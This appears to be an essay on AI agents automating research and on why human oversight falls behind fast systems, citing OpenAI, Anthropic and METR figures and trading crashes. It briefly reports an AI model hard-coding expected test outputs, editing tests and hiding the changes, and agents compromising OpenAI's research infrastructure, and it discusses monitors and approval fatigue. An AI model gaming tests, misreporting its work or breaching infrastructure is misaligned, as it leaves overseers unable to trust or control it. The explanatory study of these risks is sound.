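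A formal proof also covers only what someone has formalized. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere must also match it in the finer sense needed for calculus. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the proof checker Lean accepted the construction of one counterexample. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the six accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many.

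### Laboratories

Checking an idea in mathematics takes almost no time or money. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedicine is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. A self-driving laboratory, in which robots carry out experiments and software chooses the next ones, can remove people from most of the loop, but each experiment still takes just as long.

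*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues) describes a laboratory whose agents write the robots' control programs and practice them in simulation. In one experiment, the laboratory made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light hits them. The robots prepared 96 small wells in 19 stages, each well with a different mixture, and the mixtures then stayed at 60 °C for eight hours. Researchers set the goals and approved the plans.

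Suppose a chemist runs an eight-hour reaction like this one and has to read each result before starting the next. Working ordinary office hours, she can start one a day, or five a week. A closed loop could start three a day, seven days a week, for a total of 21, or about four times as many. A more intelligent AI could not increase that number.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an agent that operates an instrument for separating and identifying chemicals, within limits that people have set. Its task was to find which oxidant gave the highest yield of a dye. In a simulation that replayed real measurements, the agent reached the best condition at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 in a random order. It saved time by choosing each measurement in turn, so it needed about half as many.

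The A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, runs overnight with nobody in the building. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher and that each result feeds into the next experiment. But if a rack jams or a powder runs out, everything stops. A graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from home. Unlike a software crash, which a program can recover from by restarting itself, a physical fault such as a spilled sample may have to wait until someone wakes up.

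### Where closed loops break

The loop improves whatever the automatic checker measures, whether or not that is what the user cares about. The hydrologist told her agent to lower the average error over five years, or 1,825 days. Suppose ten of those days had floods. A change that makes the forecast 1 centimeter more accurate on ordinary days and 1 meter less accurate on flood days lowers the average error by about 0.4 centimeters. The agent would keep this change, even though flood days are the only days when houses are at risk.

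A score can also be misleading when the instruments work perfectly. *AI Agents Autonomously Complete a Closed-Loop Wet-Lab Test* (Zhang, 2026, in Chinese) describes a Google system that designs molecules, tests them with a liquid-handling robot and adjusts its designs. The system seemed to have found molecules that were better at recognizing the protein myoglobin, but controls (comparison tests that should come out negative) showed that they weren't really recognizing it. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google still has scientists review the designs, check the plans and supervise the robot.

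A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of new materials in days. After outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, the journal published a correction. The laboratory had no automatic way to check either question that was as reliable as its robots.

Any loop that makes many attempts can also keep changes that scored well only by luck. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, and each score varies a little by chance. The best of the 100 will score about 2.5 standard deviations better than the original (a standard deviation is the typical size of the chance variation), and a rule that keeps whatever scores best will keep that change. Karpathy had some protection against this because he tried his agent's 20 changes on a larger model and they still helped. The hydrologist could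 test changes on a sixth year of records that the agent never sees, provided she doesn't use it so often that it becomes another target.

Agents can also raise the score without doing the work. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, occasionally wrote programs that returned the exact values a test expected instead of solving the problem. Sometimes it changed the tests. Some users found that it hid what it had done in other files. To prevent this kind of cheating, autoresearch puts the scoring code in a file that the agent may not edit, and *PostTrainBench* forbids agents to alter the evaluation program or train on the test questions. These restrictions would not stop the hydrologist's agent from finding the file of gauge readings and copying them as its forecasts. Cheating is much harder in Lean, but a badly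 written formal statement may have an easy proof, and a system that tries thousands of approaches is likely to find it.

Errors that get past the checker accumulate because each round builds on the last. If every round has a 1 percent chance of introducing an unnoticed error, the chance of completing 100 rounds without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37 percent. A checker that catches nine out of ten of these errors raises that to about 90 percent. A formal proof can run to many thousands of steps because Lean checks every step.

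Agents make this worse when they lose track of what they have already tried. In the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, two methods that relied on a mid-sized language model could see the results of every earlier trial, but 48 and 61 percent of their trials still ran out of memory and crashed. Random search, which doesn't learn from earlier trials, crashed in 56 percent. Trials with better models crashed much less often. *ATTUNE* keeps a permanent record of every run outside the model, so that a new session can pick up where the last one stopped. Its agent also writes down general lessons for future projects, but a person must review them before they go into the shared catalog, where a wrong lesson could affect every later run, not just the one it came from.

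Some aims have no score, such as making the forecast easy for farmers to understand. The hydrologist could have another AI system grade each version for clarity. The agent could then keep revising without her, but it would be writing to satisfy the grader, and she would have to ask some farmers whether they agree with the grades. The same difficulty makes it hard to predict how AI will do in other fields from its results in mathematics. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote the day after the October release that it could be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean in a field where answers can be verified. OpenAI had disclosed too little for him to tell.

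Importance is hard to score too, though people have begun to try. Leech and colleagues measured the October results partly against an AI-generated list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's model had apparently solved 90 of them. Nobody has a comparable measure of how well people understand the solutions. Aaronson, whose own conjecture was settled a month later, said he was tired from the endless supply of proofs and wondered when, if ever, there would be time to digest them.

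## How much people still do when agents do the work

AI companies use agents to build their next models. Two of the largest have begun to publish figures on what those agents do, which makes AI research the best-measured case of people handing over parts of an intellectual job. AI research also involves every kind of step, from choosing a question to waiting for a long training run.

### Agents at OpenAI

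OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for a total of about 25 hours for every eight hours of human work. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked.

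The three-quarters figure is based on running time, which is a poor measure of how much of the research agents do. An hour an agent spends on a hopeless idea counts as much as an hour it spends fixing a serious bug. If agents did the same tasks twice as fast, the figure would fall. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain the computing infrastructure.

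By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or nearly 46 hours of running time, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent half of an eight-hour day reading what her agents had done would have about five minutes for each hour of their work. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher's usage cost $2,400 a day, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day.

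For the September report, OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by kind of work, using a list from Epoch AI that covers deciding what to work on, design, building, running, analysis and communication. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

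OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, which makes planning look smaller than it is. A decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the program that led to the decision runs to thousands of lines. Planning would be a small share of the output even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's description of the work is better evidence that people still plan. In that description, people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

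Researchers now ask colleagues for help with broken experiments much less than they used to. Attendance at several teams' office hours fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main support channels also declined, apparently because researchers were asking agents instead.

### What agents finish without help

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with an uncertain outcome. The success rate rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once. An intervention may take only a minute, but an agent that needs one overnight can sit idle until morning.

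The sequel, OpenAI's November *Research acceleration* (2026), has the subtitle "The jagged frontier". Its estimates, as The Rundown AI reports them, are for tasks that agents completed with nobody stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and their choices changed over those seven months. That change could in principle explain the whole improvement. Suppose agents always complete 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If 26 percent of the delegated tasks are easy, agents complete 23 percent of the total. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the easy share to 72 percent, agents complete 46 percent without having become more capable.

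The true effect of delegation is unlikely to be that large, and it may even be in the opposite direction. In September, OpenAI said researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks over time. If the tasks within each row of the table also became harder, the figures understate how much the agents improved. To separate the agents' improvement from changes in the tasks, OpenAI would have to give its October agents a sample of March's tasks.

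The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). People are therefore still left with some of the programming as well as the thinking. A check on a training run usually has a definite question, such as whether the run has crashed. Inference code has to be fast and work with a lot of other code, which may be why agents struggle with it.

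OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to its best agents. The median answer was 40 percent of the headcount. If a team's output were proportional to its size, this would mean that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, since the remaining 60 percent would do the work of the whole team. That increase is small compared with the growth in running time, and it is based on people's guesses about a hypothetical trade.

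### Anthropic's index

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tries to measure the whole job, including work that nobody delegates. The company rates its research tasks on a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

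In August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. It collaborated or played a larger role in over 90 percent of the work, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. ITHome's *Anthropic: Claude Already Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D Work* (2026, in Chinese) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the rating.

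A model that rates its own contribution may overestimate it. That would inflate the 26 percent, but it would less convincingly explain such a steep rise in six months. The figure also can't be compared with OpenAI's 46 percent, which is a success rate on tasks that researchers had already decided to delegate. Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work, weighted by the time people would spend on it, and includes tasks that a person supervised.

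Output figures are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude writes much of the code while the engineer directs and reviews. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines and ignores quality. If the extra lines were all as good as the old ones, and writing code used to take half of an engineer's time, then by Amdahl's law, writing it eight times as fast would make the whole job only 1.8 times as fast.

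### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The measures so far describe activity inside the companies, but METR tried to find out whether the models themselves were improving faster and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the question from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

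Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

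That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper. However, the newest unreleased models continued the faster trend, which makes a single jump in capability a less likely explanation.

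METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 percent by its subjective estimate. On a simple reading of that figure, if progress is now twice the old rate, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another recalled that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and now tried far more of their ideas.

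Staff who answered informal polls with emoji said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, though it is close to the tenfold gain that Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from METR's overall estimate.

A twelvefold gain for researchers can be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. If the researchers' own work used to fill about 55 percent of the time and everything else takes as long as before, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of two. Even infinitely fast researchers could then raise the overall speedup only to 2.2, because training runs and other waiting would still take the other 45 percent of the original time.

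*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Either the staff exaggerated their own speedup, or the simple calculation leaves out something important. It may leave out that researchers with more time can choose better experiments and so learn more from the same computing power.

Readers can't check the finding about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a narrower conclusion from the doubling of progress alone. Some economists had expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to keep extra research labor from helping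 much. Davidson thinks the doubling shows that the strongest form of that view is wrong, but that computing power could still become a bottleneck later.

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

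The redactions matter because the private evidence has already differed from the public account. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version. Its best guess was slightly under two, which it suspected was an overestimate, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

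The assessment is therefore good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, weaker evidence that AI is the main cause, and even weaker evidence of how long the acceleration can continue. It mainly covers well-specified tasks that an automatic checker can grade. It is mostly about AI that helps people do research, although staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

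### Why the same figures fit both views

Experts had predicted that figures like these might not settle the argument. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Most participants with strong opinions expected either rapid progress toward a very high degree of automation or slower progress that would level off much earlier.

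Some observers see the use of AI in research as the first stage of Good's intelligence explosion. Others compare it to the change from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets. Those inventions also automated much of the work and made programmers and accountants far more productive, and people found other things to do. Either group could cite a successful machine learning researcher at the workshop, who described well-chosen tasks that AI finished in 30 minutes and that would have taken him hours.

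Toner and colleagues explain that the groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not lead them to agree. For example, two laboratories might have AI that does its share of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. As both automate half, then three-quarters, then nine-tenths of the work, research becomes 2, 4 and 10 times as fast in each. Every measurement at the two laboratories is the same up to this point. AI then learns to do the last tenth in the first laboratory, so no human step limits the speed any longer, but it never does in the second, where research stays at 10 times the old speed.

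The figures published since the workshop leave the same room for disagreement:

| Finding | If full automation is coming | If AI is an extension of software tools |
|---|---|---|
| Agents complete twice the share of 2-to-4-hour tasks without help | Longer tasks will follow | People have learned which tasks to delegate |
| Planning is a minimal share of agents' output | Planning is among the last steps to go | Planning is the step that stays with people |
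| Anthropic's progress has doubled | Each model speeds up work on the next | Faster coding has brought a gain that will level off |
| Claude leads 26 percent of the work but none of it is fully autonomous | The share was under 1 percent six months earlier | A person still supervises all of it |

Some rows in the table's right-hand column have become harder to defend. METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The gain from coding tools could still level off, but it is already larger than many people who study it expected. It is still unclear whether AI can take over the steps that currently limit the speed. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.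 Both groups would expect that too, at least for a while.

Direct measurements of the steps people still do would help most. Toner and colleagues wanted companies to disclose more about how automated their research is, because the public at the time depended almost entirely on scattered voluntary releases. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published much more, but the releases are still voluntary.

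### Outside the laboratories

Most people who use AI don't work at a company that builds it, and they do more of the work themselves than people at those companies. Anthropic's Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude as augmentation or automation. A conversation counts as augmentation if the user is learning something, developing work with Claude or asking it to check work already done. It counts as automation if the user gives an instruction and takes the result, or only passes error messages back until the program runs.

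In the January 2026 edition, which covers conversations from November 2025, augmentation made up 52 percent of use on Claude's consumer site and automation 45 percent. Augmentation had led by 57 to 43 in the first edition, in February 2025, but automation was slightly ahead in the September 2025 edition. Automation was much more common among businesses that build Claude into their own software, making up 77 percent of their use in the September edition.

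A company that builds a system to sort 10,000 invoices has usually already decided that nobody will discuss each invoice with the model, so it isn't surprising that such use is mostly automated. The consumer figures may also overstate how far people have stopped taking part. Someone who copies error messages from one window to another is still doing part of the work, even if it requires no thought, and the work stops when she leaves.

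Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Long turns account for more of the agent's working time than the median suggests, because one 45-minute turn lasts as long as 60 turns of 45 seconds. Still, most requests to an agent at the time ended quickly and left the next move to the user. Stronger models have come out since, so typical runs may now be longer.

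The longest turns grew steadily longer, without sudden jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users were also becoming more willing to leave the agent alone. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching for trouble, which works only if they notice it.

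### Which steps have changed hands

In AI research, the five steps of the work loop have moved by very different amounts:

| Step | Who does it in AI laboratories in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Set an aim | People |
| Propose | Mostly people for major ideas, with agents beginning to contribute |
| Carry out | Largely agents, with people taking over many of the harder tasks |
| Check | Programs and AI systems first, people for a small selection and for important results |
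| Decide what comes next | Agents within a task, people between tasks |

AI has taken over more of the checking than complaints about review suggest. Toner and colleagues describe how AI companies use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, which once required human judgment. Anthropic also uses AI to monitor its agents. ITHome reports that one monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and only the 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000, reach a person.

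People still check results and decide whether to use them. The Rundown AI gives an example from Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer only had to make that decision. But if she approves because the tests passed and she has no time to look further, her approval adds no further check. Checks before release can also miss errors. On October 7, the day after OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical results, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument that other work depended on.

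The most recent change is in who proposes ideas. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, the company's staff credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Some staff also complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgment. Both accounts can be true if agents produce valuable ideas among many bad ones and people have to pick them out.

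Agents routinely decide the next step in a task, such as which file to open or which test to rerun. Between tasks, people still choose which results deserve a larger experiment, and they can stop the work altogether. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training environments. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI reports that these decisions sharply reduced the computing power used for reinforcement learning. Separate restrictions on its Astra models in August barely changed the total, because other models used most of the computing power this freed.

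Setting the aim is the only step for which neither company reports any transfer to AI, but a transfer could be hard to detect. If an agent suggests in one sentence what to study next and a researcher agrees, the suggestion adds almost nothing to the agent's running time or output, and the records would still list the project as the researcher's own.

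## Why human oversight falls behind fast systems

A person can oversee a system by approving each action before it happens, by watching with the power to stop it, or by reviewing its work afterwards. Engineers often call approval "human in the loop" and watching "human on the loop".

Suppose each round of the hydrologist's overnight run consists of 50 actions, such as editing a file or running a command. If she takes ten seconds to approve each action, the night's 6,000 actions will take her almost 17 hours. If she only watches, the agent keeps taking ten actions a minute while she reacts. If she needs two minutes to notice a fault, work out what is wrong and stop the agent, it will take 20 more actions. An agent ten times as fast would take 200. Reading the log in the morning doesn't slow the agent, but by then a mistake in the first round may have affected the 119 rounds after it.

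| Kind of oversight | Time the person needs | What happens when the system acts faster |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Enough to understand each action before it happens | The system waits, or the person approves without looking |
| Watching with power to stop | Enough to notice a fault, understand it and stop the system before the harm is serious | More harm builds up before the stop |
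| Reviewing afterwards | Any amount, if she finishes before someone relies on the result or the harm becomes permanent | Unread records pile up, and faults stay hidden for longer |

Licklider worried about expensive computers standing idle while people thought. A system that a person only watches or reviews keeps running while she thinks, so the problem with her slowness is what the system does before she responds.

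### Automated trading

Financial markets have dealt with this problem for longer than most fields. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US stock indexes were already down more than 4 percent. In what became known as the flash crash, they then fell another 5 to 6 percent in minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the regulators' joint report, which TraderPlanet quotes.

Shortly before the fall, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on a stock index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have managed the sale personally but used a program. The program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon fast trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth.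 This raised the volume and made the program sell faster into a falling market. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

The program was not the only cause. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner of the US futures regulator, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and buyers were already scarce. The shock then spread to other markets within minutes. People following events on their screens often saw outdated quotes. ForexLive (2010) reports that for more than five minutes, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities ran 5 to 20 seconds late or more.

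Knight Capital, a trading firm, had a similar problem on August 1, 2012, but this time the fault was in one company's software. Knight had left an old, unused function in the program that routed its orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight installed new code in that program incorrectly in late July, and some orders then triggered the old function, which could not detect when an order had been filled. The SEC reported that while handling 212 small customer orders, the program made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes and left Knight with billions of dollars in shares it didn't want. Knight lost more than $460 million.

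Nobody could have approved those trades one by one, because at one a second it would have taken 46 days without a break. Staff had the power to stop the router, but it was of limited use until they knew what to stop. Investment Executive reports that the fault had generated automated emails before the market opened, but Knight didn't act on them. Once trading began, staff had to find the cause while the router kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse.

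Some price movements are over before a person can react. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched about five years of US stock trades for sudden crashes and spikes. They found 18,520 cases in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all within 1.5 seconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realize that her king is in danger. Events shorter than that were especially common and followed a different statistical pattern from longer ones, which Johnson and colleagues attributed to computer programs competing with one another.

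The explanation is open to dispute. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) studied similar events and blamed market rules, in particular a type of order that can sweep through one exchange without checking for better prices elsewhere. But whatever causes these events, they are too short for anyone to notice and step in, so any protection has to be in place beforehand.

### What circuit breakers do

During the flash crash, the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the index futures for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover. A rule that triggers such a pause is called a circuit breaker. Under current US rules, during most of the trading day, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes, and a 13 percent fall halts it for another 15 minutes. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. If the price of a single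 stock stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for at least five minutes.

People set a stock market circuit breaker's limit in advance, when they have time to think about how far prices should be allowed to fall. When prices reach that limit, the breaker halts trading at machine speed, whatever the reason for the fall. The pause gives people time to look at what has happened.

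Markets suit this arrangement unusually well. Price is a single number that everyone can measure, and every order has to pass through an exchange that can refuse it. A short halt does little damage because shares can still be traded when it ends. Exchanges can also cancel some trades afterwards. They canceled over 20,000 after the flash crash, all at prices more than 60 percent away from the shares' value moments earlier.

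When an agent works on a company's computers, there is no price to monitor, and stopping it halfway through moving a database may do more harm than letting it finish or never starting. Companies can still limit some quantities, such as how much an agent spends or how many files it deletes in an hour, but they have to limit the right one. Most of the harm at Knight came from the size of its own holdings. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that Knight's risk monitor could not stop orders automatically because it had no link to the system that entered them. Knight's unwanted positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average, so an automatic limit of $400 million would have stopped the router in about three minutes.

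### How many agents one person can supervise

In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young University worked out how many robots one operator could control. They called the number *fan-out*:

agents per person = (time an agent runs unattended / attention it needs) + 1

Suppose an agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's attention. While it runs, she can attend to six other agents for five minutes each, so she can supervise seven in total.

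If the agents become ten times as fast, each runs for three minutes. Each result still takes five minutes to read, so fan-out falls to 3/5 + 1, or 1.6, and she can no longer keep even two agents busy. She still gets through 12 results an hour, the same as with seven slow agents, because she can't read any faster. To supervise seven of the fast agents, she would have to spend only 30 seconds on each result.

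She could give the fast agents tasks ten times as large, so that each again runs for 30 minutes. If the results then take 15 minutes to read, she can supervise three agents. This is probably the best use of faster agents, but each result now contains much more work in which she could miss a fault.

The formula also overestimates fan-out. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied people operating several drones at once, pointed out that drones wait when two need help at the same time or when the operator has lost track of what one was doing. If the supervisor in the example needs two minutes to remember what each agent was working on, fan-out drops from 7 to 5.3 even before the agents get faster. Agents that pass work to one another are even harder to supervise. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) says that errors can grow as one agent's output becomes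 another's input, and that it becomes hard to tell which agent was at fault.

In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes running three or four agent sessions at once and checking in when he needs to. He can do this partly because he doesn't approve each action. But when the agent reviews code for other teams on his behalf, he reads every comment before it goes out.

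### Lapses of attention and habitual approval

Fan-out assumes that a person reviewing an agent's work is paying attention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators in automated industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over when the automation fails. (Licklider had noticed something similar in the control systems of the 1950s.) The operator has to take over when something unusual has happened, but she rarely runs the plant by hand and so gets out of practice, especially if the automation is reliable.

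Bainbridge noticed a second difficulty, which applies even to a perfectly alert operator. Engineers give a decision to a computer because it can decide faster and take more factors into account. If so, the operator can't check in real time whether it is deciding correctly. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

People are also bad at watching for rare events. In experiments in the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small, regular steps and to press a key whenever it jumped twice as far. They missed more jumps after the first half hour than during it. An AI agent's user has a similar job if she must read hundreds of harmless commands to find the one that would delete her files.

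Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Ahmed and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where clinicians who get too many warnings stop responding to the important ones.

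The best data on habitual approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of habit because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. In a more informative controlled experiment, an outside vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with the agent. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

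These testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, because they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support a change it was making to its product. But ordinary users don't seem to value the prompts much either. About 62 percent have at some point turned them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with no prompts.

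However, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They see a plan once, before the work begins, and it describes something they care about. Some rejections are probably requests for changes, and approving a plan doesn't show whether the agent will follow it. Even so, people evidently use their judgment when they are asked rarely and about something that matters. They may exercise more real oversight by reviewing one plan than by answering fifty prompts about individual commands.

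### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

A tired reviewer can recover overnight, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents also do reviewers slower, more lasting damage. The paper sums this up as "oversight degrades the overseer".

Their argument extends Bainbridge's. To judge an agent's work, a person has to know the subject, keep track of what the agent is doing and be willing to doubt it. People develop and maintain these abilities by doing the work they now hand over to the agent. They then rely on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, have assumed that code is correct because it passes its tests, or that an agent will do what its plan describes. Beginners may be worse off, because they might never learn enough to notice a mistake.

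Mitchell and colleagues then describe a feedback loop. Companies often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favor confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful reading even less likely. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a developer measures approval and treats it as a sign of good work.

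The feedback loop is still mostly a prediction, and the evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Much of it comes from users' own accounts and short studies of chatbots, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These don't show that someone who supervises agents for years will become worse at it. Some of the best field evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, experienced doctors there found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The difference is large, but the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time.

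Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she is supposed to authorize as a long plan unfolds. They also doubt that she will have time to adapt, because agents are changing so quickly. They partly agree with the objection that better logs and explanations will solve the problem, but point out that people seldom read explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can make someone trust a wrong answer.

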